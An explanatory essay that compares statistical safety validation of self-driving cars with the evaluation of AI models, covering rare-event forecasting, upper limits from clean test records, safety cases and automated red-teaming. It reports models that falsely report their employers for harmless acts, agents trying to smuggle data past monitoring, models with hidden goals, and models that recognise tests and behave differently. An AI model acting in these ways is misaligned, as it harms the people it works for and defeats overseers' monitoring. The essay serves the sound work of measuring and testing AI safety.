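The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These errors matter less than their size suggests, because many of the probabilities were tiny. Predicting one in a trillion when the true probability is one in a billion would rarely change a decision about release.

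The probabilities were tiny partly because of how the team measured them. They computed the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass through the model. The same information in other words didn't count. Angell and colleagues criticise this as a hand-made stand-in for the risk. Jones and colleagues knew of the problem and ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers per query and checking each for a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When the larger set had a query above 50% but the test set didn't, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. These larger sets had at most 10,000 queries, so the forecasts didn't have to extrapolate as far.

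A third experiment used 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set up a model for a particular job) and multiple-choice questions about a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average forecasting error on individual questions was only 0.06 orders of magnitude. But a model's multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

Measuring elicitation probabilities has since come to require fewer samples. Angell and colleagues add a steering signal to a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for the difference by importance sampling. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but they need access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another estimation method and suggests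 using its results in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

### Which queries the forecast is about

The method assumes that the test queries and the queries a model receives in use come from the same distribution. This held in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. In practice, users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest using past traffic or a small beta test as the test set, and leave changes in the distribution to later work.

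The forecast can also fail when the distribution stays the same. The straight line works if the worst query in 100,000 is a more extreme version of the worst queries in 1,000. Suppose instead that one query in 50,000 uses an unusual trick that succeeds half the time. A test set of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case the trick has no effect on the ten highest scores. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%, even though a set of that size has an 86% chance of containing a query that succeeds half the time. This is Koopman's problem again, since measuring known kinds of failure doesn't reveal kinds that haven't come up.

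Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% as the test set and the other 70% to stand in for real use. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the larger set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. Also, if they assigned each rewording to a set at random, as their description suggests, most requests in the larger set also had a rewording in the test set.

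Newer work shows most clearly how much the choice of queries matters. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much more recent than the models Jones and colleagues used. On the two commercial models, they measured the chance of a runaway answer, such as one of at least 20,000 tokens. Runaway answers waste computing power but aren't otherwise harmful. Each query was a string of 40 tokens that a random procedure picked from a small language model's vocabulary.

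Eshra and colleagues sample rare, very long answers in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on high reasoning effort, they ran 1,000 queries and kept the tenth with the longest answers, all at least 878 tokens. They made variations of those queries and again kept the top tenth, this time at least 1,719 tokens. One more round raised the cut-off to 8,118, and about a third of the answers in the next set reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the shares gives an estimated rate for answers that long of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000, from 3,700 queries. The same number of random queries would have produced about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 on its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%. The figures for these two commercial models are less certain because the estimates were compared with direct sampling only for some of the open models.

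Using a different small model to generate the queries changed some estimates by up to 100-fold. For one open model from Nvidia, the estimated chance of a runaway answer was 55% with one set of queries and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as a comparison of models under identical conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, avoids having to invent a distribution, but it is unlikely to detect very rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 12% chance of appearing in a sample of 1.3 million, and its absence would only put an upper limit on its rate. A developer could combine the two methods by measuring elicitation probabilities on real conversations and extrapolating from the highest ones. Williams and colleagues suggest stating expected rates of misbehaviour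 before a release and comparing them with the rates users then encounter. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only against more queries from the same generator.

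## How much risk remains when every test is passed

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues start from measured chances of failure. Often a tester has only a record of passes, but can still use it to estimate an upper limit on how often the system fails.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system passes n independent tests, each with the same chance p of failure. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

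95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n.

After 300 passes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 passes cannot establish that. The 3 would be 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the death-free distance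 to 64 million miles, but cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

These distances only set an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more miles to reach 96 deaths. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles by the same method.

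Aviation engineers had already met this problem. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticizes Kalra and Paddock for omitting two aerospace papers published almost 25 years before theirs. In civil aviation, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through flight hours alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop.

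### From an acceptable risk to a test distance

ISO 21448 uses the same calculation to decide how far to drive, and it has two terms for the steps. An acceptance criterion is a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". A validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) examines both terms closely.

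The standard's own example is automatic emergency braking, which may brake for no reason and cause the car behind to hit it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reconstruct the steps:

1. Choose a benchmark. Here it is how often human drivers have rear-end collisions, found by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions.
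2. Set the acceptance criterion. If people have one rear-end collision every 500,000 km (an invented figure), the developer might add a safety factor of two and accept one unintended braking per million km.
3. Derive the validation target. At 95% confidence, this is three million km without a single unintended braking.
4. Drive the distance on routes that cover the situations the car will meet.

Choosing the benchmark involves a value judgement, and the standard permits several principles for making it, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably possible, matching the safety of existing systems, or causing less harm than the system prevents. Two developers can apply different principles to the same car and get very different test distances.

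Putze and colleagues also found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions depend on the term. The standard defines risk in terms of injuries, but in places it applies the acceptance criterion to behaviour instead. The example above does this by using a limit on collisions as a limit on unintended braking, even though most unintended braking causes no collision. If one in ten instances led to a collision, the car could brake unintentionally ten times as often and still meet the limit on collisions, and the test distance would fall from 3 million km to 300,000 km.

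### Ways to cut the distance

That correction is one of ten ways to cut test driving that Betschinske and colleagues review. Another splits a failure into a trigger and the car's response to it. For example, a car can fail to notice an object in its lane only if an object is there. Suppose the acceptable rate is one such failure in 100 million miles, and the car meets an object once every 10,000 miles. The car may then miss at most one object in 10,000, which a tester could show with 30,000 encounters and no misses.

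Waiting for 30,000 objects to turn up on the road would take the same 300 million miles as before, so the reduction in mileage comes entirely from staging the encounters or replaying recordings made by older cars. Betschinske and colleagues point out that developers would have to show that the old recordings resemble what the new car will meet, and that nobody has established how. The estimate of how often objects turn up also has a margin of error, so to have 95% confidence overall, the tester needs 97.5% in each of the two estimates.

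Redundancy could reduce the testing needed by far more. Suppose a car may miss at most one pedestrian in 100 million, and either its camera or its radar can stop it alone. If the two sensors' errors are independent, each sensor may miss up to one pedestrian in 10,000. Showing that takes 30,000 encounters per sensor without a miss, instead of 300 million for the whole car. But if 1% of the pedestrians the camera misses are also invisible to the radar, perhaps because something blocks both, the car misses one in a million. That is 100 times the limit, and 30,000 encounters per sensor would not reveal it.

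The other proposals include using prior knowledge, driving routes with more hazards, and simulation. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that all ten have missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and that nothing they found can fully replace driving on real roads. The standard's own calculation would require a distance too long to drive, and industry may settle for less. A draft specification suggests that cars that drive themselves but hand back control on request need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems.

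### When to stop testing

A validation target sets the distance testers must drive, and any failure before the end means the system has not passed. Testers can't simply extend the drive after a failure, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass. Restarting the test has a similar problem if the fixes don't work. A car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, but if its developer runs the whole test ten times with useless fixes in between, the chance that it passes at least once is 40%.

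Scenario-based testing has no such stopping rule, according to Zhao and colleagues. Even full coverage would leave the chance of a crash in a random scenario unknown, so they propose estimating that chance directly. If testers draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often the car will meet them, then n scenarios without a failure again give the 3/n limit. Testers would then have a stopping rule, but only if they know how often each scenario occurs.

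Prior knowledge can also shorten a test. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports about the car before the test, such as a modest confidence that its failure rate is below some value. The assessor then uses whichever prior belief consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result. Other models extrapolate the trend in failures as engineers find and fix faults. Zhao and colleagues warn that these models can occasionally be seriously wrong and are especially unreliable for systems that already fail very rarely.

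### What 271 million miles show about deaths

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58). The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses public crash reports, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods.

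At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. Any it counts are among the roughly three serious crashes. The 95% upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal and 2.9 if all of them were, and neither figure is below the human rate.

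Waymo also has indirect evidence from a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The large fall in serious injuries also suggests fewer deaths but doesn't prove it, since a system could have few crashes that are nearly all fatal. Waymo gives this possibility as its reason for counting serious injuries and deaths together.

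### The same limit for AI conversations

The same calculation works for a chatbot. OpenAI's sample contained 1.3 million replayed conversations. If a behaviour never appeared in a sample of that size, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 2.3 per million conversations. In a billion conversations, a number chosen for illustration, the behaviour could happen up to about 2,300 times.

That limit assumes the detector catches every instance. If it catches only half, the 1.3 million conversations count as 650,000 and the limit doubles to about 4,600 in a billion. If it catches one in ten, the limit rises to about 23,000 in a billion. Developers therefore need to measure what share of instances their detector misses, for example by planting known examples among the conversations.

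The limit also applies to only one behaviour. A developer who tracks 20 behaviours and sees none of them gets 20 limits, each with up to a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the developer needs limits of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

AI developers have one advantage over developers of self-driving cars. They can replay a hundred million conversations without waiting years or risking a death, though doing so takes money and computing power.

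### What the calculation needs

The formula is simple because it assumes that trials can be counted, are independent, and involve the same system in the same conditions. To decide whether the resulting rate is acceptable, evaluators also need a scale of severity and something to compare the rate with.

| Requirement | Driving | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of exposure | Yes, miles on similar roads | Several candidates, none standard |
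| Independent trials | Roughly | Often not |
| A fixed system | Only between software updates | Yes, for a frozen model |
| A fixed environment | Roughly, within one city | Not when attackers adapt |
| A severity scale | Yes, for injuries | No |
| A human baseline | Yes, but disputed | Rarely |

Miles are a reasonable measure of exposure as long as the roads are comparable, which is why Waymo leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little. An AI developer could count messages, conversations, tokens or tasks. A short question and a coding agent's ten-hour session might each count as one conversation, though the agent has far more chances to do damage. The number of messages is also a poor measure of misuse risk, since one successful jailbreak can be enough for an attacker.

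The limit on risk calculated from a run of passed tests assumes that the trials are independent. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so several may fail in the same unusual situation, but over millions of miles most situations are separate. AI tests can violate the assumption much more badly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* treats every answer as an independent trial and warns that this may understate the uncertainty, because answers can share causes such as the state of the server. Repeating the same prompts is a bigger problem. A tester who samples 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and sees no failures might claim a limit of three failures in a million answers. But if some prompts fail every time and the rest never do, the tester has really tried only 1,000 cases, and the limit is three in a thousand.

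**A fixed system.** In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to other safety engineers, Koopman (2025) notes that every software update could invalidate earlier experience, and updates may come weekly. Waymo pools miles from many releases because each release has too few on its own. Pooling is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect on safety, but it gives weaker evidence about the version now on the road. If a fleet drove 10 million miles without a death between updates, and only those miles counted, the upper limit on its death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

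Developers of language models have an advantage over developers of automated vehicles because they can freeze a model and run the whole test on the version they plan to release. But filters, system prompts and tools change after release, and the next model starts with no record of its own.

**A fixed environment.** Koopman makes the same objection about changes in the places where cars drive. These are usually gradual in a city the car already serves, but AI users can change more quickly, for example when a company connects its model to email. Attackers will look for the inputs that the test conversations lacked, so a limit based on ordinary use doesn't apply to them.

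**Severity.** Waymo defines a serious crash using the injury classes in US police reports. Putze and colleagues note that ISO's definition of harm covers injury to people but not damage to property. Aviation sorts failures into five classes and sets stricter limits for the worse ones. AI has no comparable scale. Company thresholds classify what a model can do, not how much harm each failure causes. A failure rate of 2,300 in a billion may be fine for rude replies but disastrous for working instructions for a nerve agent.

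Decades of crash data provide a human baseline for driving, but choosing the right figures is difficult. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A self-driving car operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the crash figure would make it look much worse than it is. Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle figure, adjusts it for the parts of each city where it drives, and raises the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes.

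Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, such as counting only crashes that were mostly their fault. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Robotaxis are newer than the average car and have better safety equipment, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference in safety, because an insurance study over 25 million miles, which Waymo took part in, found 90% fewer injury claims than for cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

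Hardly anyone has such data for the work AI does, for example on how often human assistants forward confidential email to the wrong person. Developers usually compare a model with its predecessor instead, which can show that the new model is better but not that it is good enough.

Even a well-measured rate is an average. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a country where all cars drive themselves and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every one of the 10,000 is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He thinks the public would reasonably reject this outcome. He proposes several separate requirements, including a record no worse than that of comparable human drivers, no extra risk for any identifiable group, and no driving that would count as negligent in a person. A very good score on one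 would not make up for failing another.

### How AI safety cases argue instead

Before each release, Waymo tests the new configuration against acceptance criteria for different kinds of hazard and puts the results into a safety case. It doesn't rely on past mileage to show that the new release is safe. Crash statistics are used later to check whether this process works.

AI developers have more reason to argue this way, because they lack much of what they would need for the calculation. They don't need a failure rate to argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, but once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, they have to argue that safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable.

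The UK AI Security Institute has helped write worked examples of such arguments for hypothetical models. One concerns an AI agent that works inside its developer's company and might try to smuggle out data. A red team gets models to attempt this in a copy of the real working environment, and the developer measures how often the controls stop them. The argument then depends on showing that the red team drew out the model's full ability, that the controls work at least as well in real use, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the test to the real risk. In another example, about misuse, red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses this to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up.

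Suppose the red team tries 300 times to smuggle out data and fails every time. By the 3/n limit, the chance of success could still be 1% per attempt, and an agent with 1,000 equally good opportunities would then almost certainly succeed. The developer therefore also has to rely on catching failed attempts. If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each failed attempt, and the company shuts the agent down the first time this happens, the agent's overall chance of success falls to about 5%. Testers need far fewer attempts to estimate the 20% than the 1%.

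Layered safeguards raise the same question as the camera and the radar. If a model wrongly complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and a monitor independently misses one harmful answer in 1,000, one harmful request in a million gets through both. But a disguised wording that fools the model may well fool a monitor built on a similar model. Testers have to attack both layers together to find out how often this happens.

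Safety cases have critics in other industries too. The people who write one usually want the system approved, so they may look only for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the most serious dangers.

Koopman has a different objection to arguing hazard by hazard. A fleet that drives as well as an average 18-year-old might have no specific defect that anyone could identify and fix. It could therefore pass as free of unreasonable risk, yet make the roads more dangerous than they are now. Similarly, an AI safety case that considers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control one at a time could miss a general increase in smaller harms.

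Zhao and colleagues think that without better statistics, scenario tests may be of limited use in a formal safety argument. The AI examples have a similar weakness, because they often have to rely on expert judgement to get from test results to real risk. A model that recognises the test and behaves differently would also undermine that step. If the developer lets outsiders read the written case and examine the evidence, they can at least criticise these assumptions.

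## Searching for failures: driving falsification and automated red-teaming

Tests drawn at random from normal use seldom hit a rare failure, so testers who want to find rare failures have to look for them on purpose. Driving engineers call this falsification, a directed search for a situation in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. The equivalent for language models is automated red-teaming. Both use the same loop:

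1. Propose a test.
2. Run the system on it.
3. Score how close the system came to breaking the requirement.
4. Use the score to propose a better test, and start again.

### How near misses guide the search

Testers often score a cut-in by the smallest time to collision during the run. Suppose the car closes on the other vehicle at 30 km/h, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². With an initial gap of 25 metres, the time to collision never falls below 2.5 seconds. With 15 metres the minimum is 1.3 seconds, and with 10.5 metres it is 0.4. The car crashes if the gap is below about 10 metres. It passes all three of the tests with longer gaps, but the search uses their falling scores to move towards shorter ones.

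*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general score called robustness. Engineers write the requirement in a formal language, and software calculates the margin by which a run satisfied it. The score is negative if the system breaks the requirement. For example, the requirement might be that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. They are safe if either distance is large enough, so the score at each moment is the larger of the two margins, and the run's score is the lowest of these values.

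The choice of score can misdirect the search. Aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally have a margin of 1,500 feet whether their altitudes differ by 50 feet or 1,000, so the search gets no reward for bringing their altitudes together until they are close horizontally.

### Adaptive stress testing

The first failure a search finds may be useless to engineers. For example, an oncoming car might swerve into the automated vehicle's lane too late for any software to avoid a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most likely failure. Its search controls the random elements of the simulation and learns by trial and error which reasonably likely sequences of events lead to a failure.

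*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for collisions involving a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The search controlled how one or two pedestrians moved and what errors the car's sensors made. At each step, it received a penalty that grew with how unusual those movements and errors were. If the run ended without a collision, it lost a further 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The run with the smallest total penalty is therefore a collision that requires little unusual movement or sensor error.

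The search found collisions in all three situations that Koren and colleagues set up. In two of them, the pedestrian was at fault and the engineers had nothing to fix. In the third, the car ignored people on the kerb until they stepped into the road, which left it too little time to stop. The researchers suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of blame.

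They also compared two search algorithms. The newer one, deep reinforcement learning, found more probable collisions in all three situations, so the "most likely failure" is only the most likely one that a given search has found. It also usually needed far fewer simulator steps, with 800,000 instead of 491 million in the first situation. The paper claims a saving of more than 99% throughout, but its figures for the second situation, 800,000 and 1.85 million, give a saving of about 57%.

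Searches of this kind also tend to find the same failure again and again. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of falsification. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues built knowledge about driving into the reward, and their search then found a wider range of failures.

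### Turning found failures into a rate

A search finds failures far more often than they occur on the road, so the share of its runs that fail isn't the failure rate in use. Importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used on small language models, corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting situation x on the road, and q(x) the probability that the search proposes it. If F is the event that the system fails, then

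P(F) = E_q[1_F(x) p(x)/q(x)],

where 1_F(x) is 1 if the system fails in situation x and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over tests drawn from q. Each failure counts for less the more the search has favoured it.

As an invented example, suppose one in 10,000 cut-ins leaves a gap of less than 10 metres, and a tester simulates 1,000 cut-ins, half of them with gaps that short.

| Cut-in | Share on the road, p | Share in the tests, q | Weight, p/q | Runs | Crashes |
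|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under 10 m | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 500 | 200 |
| Longer gap | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 500 | 0 |

The estimated crash rate is 200 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 4 in 100,000 cut-ins. The tester would need to run 25,000 randomly chosen cut-ins on average to see one crash.

The method can go wrong in two ways. First, the search can miss failures that greatly change the estimate. If one of the longer gaps had led to a crash, it would have added about 0.002, 50 times the total from all the short gaps. The search therefore has to favour every region where failures are common, including those the tester doesn't know about. Second, the assumed frequency of short gaps may be wrong. If they really make up one cut-in in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate.

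Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, extend importance sampling to whole trips through simulated traffic. They used recorded data to model how people drive. At each moment, their simulator picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the others behave naturally. A trip's weight is the product of p/q over all its moments, and most of those ratios are exactly 1.

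The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town. It estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million. As a check, Liu, Wang and colleagues ran the traffic model with human drivers only and got 2.93 crashes per million miles. This close match is limited evidence that the model is accurate, because they had tuned the frequency of human errors to fit real crash statistics. They also gave the software the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate excludes sensor failures.

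The search also found specific faults. In one small roundabout, the car got stuck while planning a new path, but only when another vehicle was in a particular position relative to it. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, the car stopped in an intersection to let through a vehicle facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights, a limitation Autoware's manual already mentioned.

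### Language models that search for failures

Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the same loop for chatbots in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. In the simplest version, the first model got no feedback, and about 3.7% of the half a million questions it wrote drew an offensive reply.

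They then used the classifier's score to train the question writer. One version trained this way drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Driving engineers had seen the same narrowing, and language model researchers responded in a similar way. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues gave the question writer an extra reward for trying something new.

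Auditing agents, which appeared in 2025, run longer investigations, holding conversations over many turns, using tools and following up anything suspicious. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested several on models with planted flaws. One agent had to work out what was wrong with a model trained to have a hidden goal. It succeeded in about 13% of runs, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. A different agent, which held hundreds of short conversations in parallel and pursued the most promising, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

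Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, takes a short description of a situation and has an auditor model act it out with the model being tested. The auditor plays the user, makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. In a trial of 111 situations on 14 models, some models tried to report their employer for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the sea.

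In 2026, *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, introduced a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that direct questioning doesn't reveal. An auditing agent's success depended on its tools, and some tools that produced useful evidence on their own didn't help the agent much.

Language models now also write driving and robotics tests. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one model proposes a scenario and a second criticises it. A simulator runs the revised version, and the scores determine whether the first model makes a similar scenario or tries something different. The whole system runs on a laptop. Hodge and colleagues report that it found more edge cases and hazards than simpler generators did.

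Results like these depend on what counts as a failure. Hüger used risk conditions suggested by a language model to pick 200 of his 1,000 camera images. In 98.5% of them, a pedestrian detector missed at least one pedestrian in a risk condition, compared with 34% of randomly chosen images. But only 366 of the 1,000 images showed any risk condition, so a random choice could hardly have scored much higher. The detector missed a smaller share of the pedestrians in the selected images (87%) than in the random ones (about 96%). The method was good at finding risk conditions, but that doesn't mean it found the images the detector handles worst.

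### Five differences between the two searches

| | Driving | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| How testers recognise a failure | The simulator registers a collision | Usually by the verdict of a judge model |
| Graded score | Yes, such as the smallest time to collision | Partly |
| Realism of the cases found | Often doubtful, but testers can estimate how likely they are | Often doubtful, and hard to measure |
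| Frequency in use, p(x) | Estimated from traffic recordings | Unknown for real queries |
| Opponents who adapt | Hardly any | Yes, for misuse |

**Recognising a failure.** A simulator tracks the position of every vehicle, so it doesn't miss collisions. Deciding whether an answer is harmful requires judgement, which testers usually leave to another language model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated judges with the majority view of human experts on 300 answers. The best judge agreed with the experts 91% of the time. It missed about 5% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless ones.

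False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a judge with those error rates would flag about 95 harmful answers in 100,000, along with more than 11,000 harmless ones. That probably overstates the problem, since the 300 answers included many difficult cases and a plain refusal is easy to recognise. But even a 0.5% false alarm rate would produce about 500 false alarms. A search makes this worse because it is rewarded for whatever the judge flags. Souly, Lu and colleagues found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that many supposedly successful jailbreaks had produced vague or useless answers.

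Judges can do better on longer transcripts if testers check them against people. For Bloom, another Anthropic tool, researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Language models have needed more help with driving. Gao, Piccinini and Betz (2025), in *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave three models 100 scenarios that all ended in a collision and asked which obstacle the car had hit. The models were right less than 25% of the time with raw coordinates, about 75% with positions relative to the car, and over 90% with distances and times to collision already calculated. The models were from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

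Automated red-teaming works better with a graded score that shows which failed prompts are closer to succeeding. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 gives most refusals the same score, so two refused prompts may both get a 1 even though one of them would succeed with a small change. A tester with access to the model's internal probabilities can instead measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a prompt produces the target behavior. It may rise from one in a billion to one in a million while every sampled answer is still a refusal. Outside attackers usually can't see these probabilities.

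**Realism.** Searches in both fields tend to find odd cases. In several of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found in simulated air traffic, a pilot first flew against the collision-avoidance system's instruction and then obeyed it, which pilots don't normally do. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes biases in how simulated drivers behave, how their vehicles move and how often situations occur. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search for strange situations may therefore miss much of the risk.

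An AI agent may also detect that it is being tested if the conversation is unrealistic. Realism matters less when testing for misuse, because a prompt that no ordinary person would write is still dangerous if an attacker can paste it in.

### Why a found jailbreak has no rate

To use importance sampling on a language model, a tester needs p(x), the probability that a user will send a particular query. Nobody knows this probability. A log of a million conversations contains mostly queries that occur once, and it gives no probability for a new query generated by a search. The tester could use a language model to stand in for the users, but the estimate then depends heavily on that model, as Eshra and colleagues found.

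Even if a tester had a good p(x), the weights would cause trouble. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if a search makes each of 50 tokens twice as likely as in real use, the text gets a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. An enormous number of similar texts may together matter a great deal, but a few thousand samples can't establish that. An ordinary question that the search hardly ever proposes could also have a huge weight, like a crash in the longer-gap row of the cut-in example. Liu and colleagues avoid the most extreme weights by altering one vehicle at a time and only at dangerous moments.

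Wu and Hilton knew the exact probability p(x) of each input only because they had made up the input distribution. Even when p(x) is known, a search that finds no triggering input is likely to give an estimate of zero, however large the true probability is.

Importance sampling does work for a model's answers to a fixed query, which is how Angell and colleagues used it, because the model computes the probability of each answer, so p is known. A tester might also try to estimate rates by category, as the example does when it treats all short gaps alike. But the share of failures within each category would have to come from queries typical of real users, and with those queries there is no search to correct for.

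With misuse, p(x) also changes once somebody finds the failure. Other road users rarely try to make a robotaxi crash, so a collision that requires a strange series of coincidences will probably stay rare. A jailbreak may be very unlikely to occur naturally, but whoever finds it can use it every day and tell others. Its low natural probability is then useful only for estimating the risk from mistakes in ordinary use.

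### What an empty search is worth

Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18. They say it is uncertain whether near-collisions were impossible in the other 82 or the search missed them. Falsification generally can't prove that a system has no failures, but a search that finds none can still count as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

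Planting flaws in a model and searching for them gives an estimate of how often the search finds flaws. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and a search finds nothing. If the search finds such flaws 13% of the time, as Anthropic's single agent did, the chance of a flaw falls only to 47%. With a success rate of 42% it falls to 37%, and with 70% to 23%. These figures assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, but real flaws may be harder to find.

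Driving testers can also treat a passed test as evidence about similar ones, because they can measure how far apart two tests are. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one cut-in would also pass similar ones, and they place tests closer together where the cut-ins are harder. Their method selected 36 cut-ins for 95% confidence, and Autoware.Universe passed them all. But that confidence depends on their assumption that there is no chance of a hidden failure near a passed test. Nobody testing AI models on text has a measure of distance that would justify even a weaker version of that assumption.

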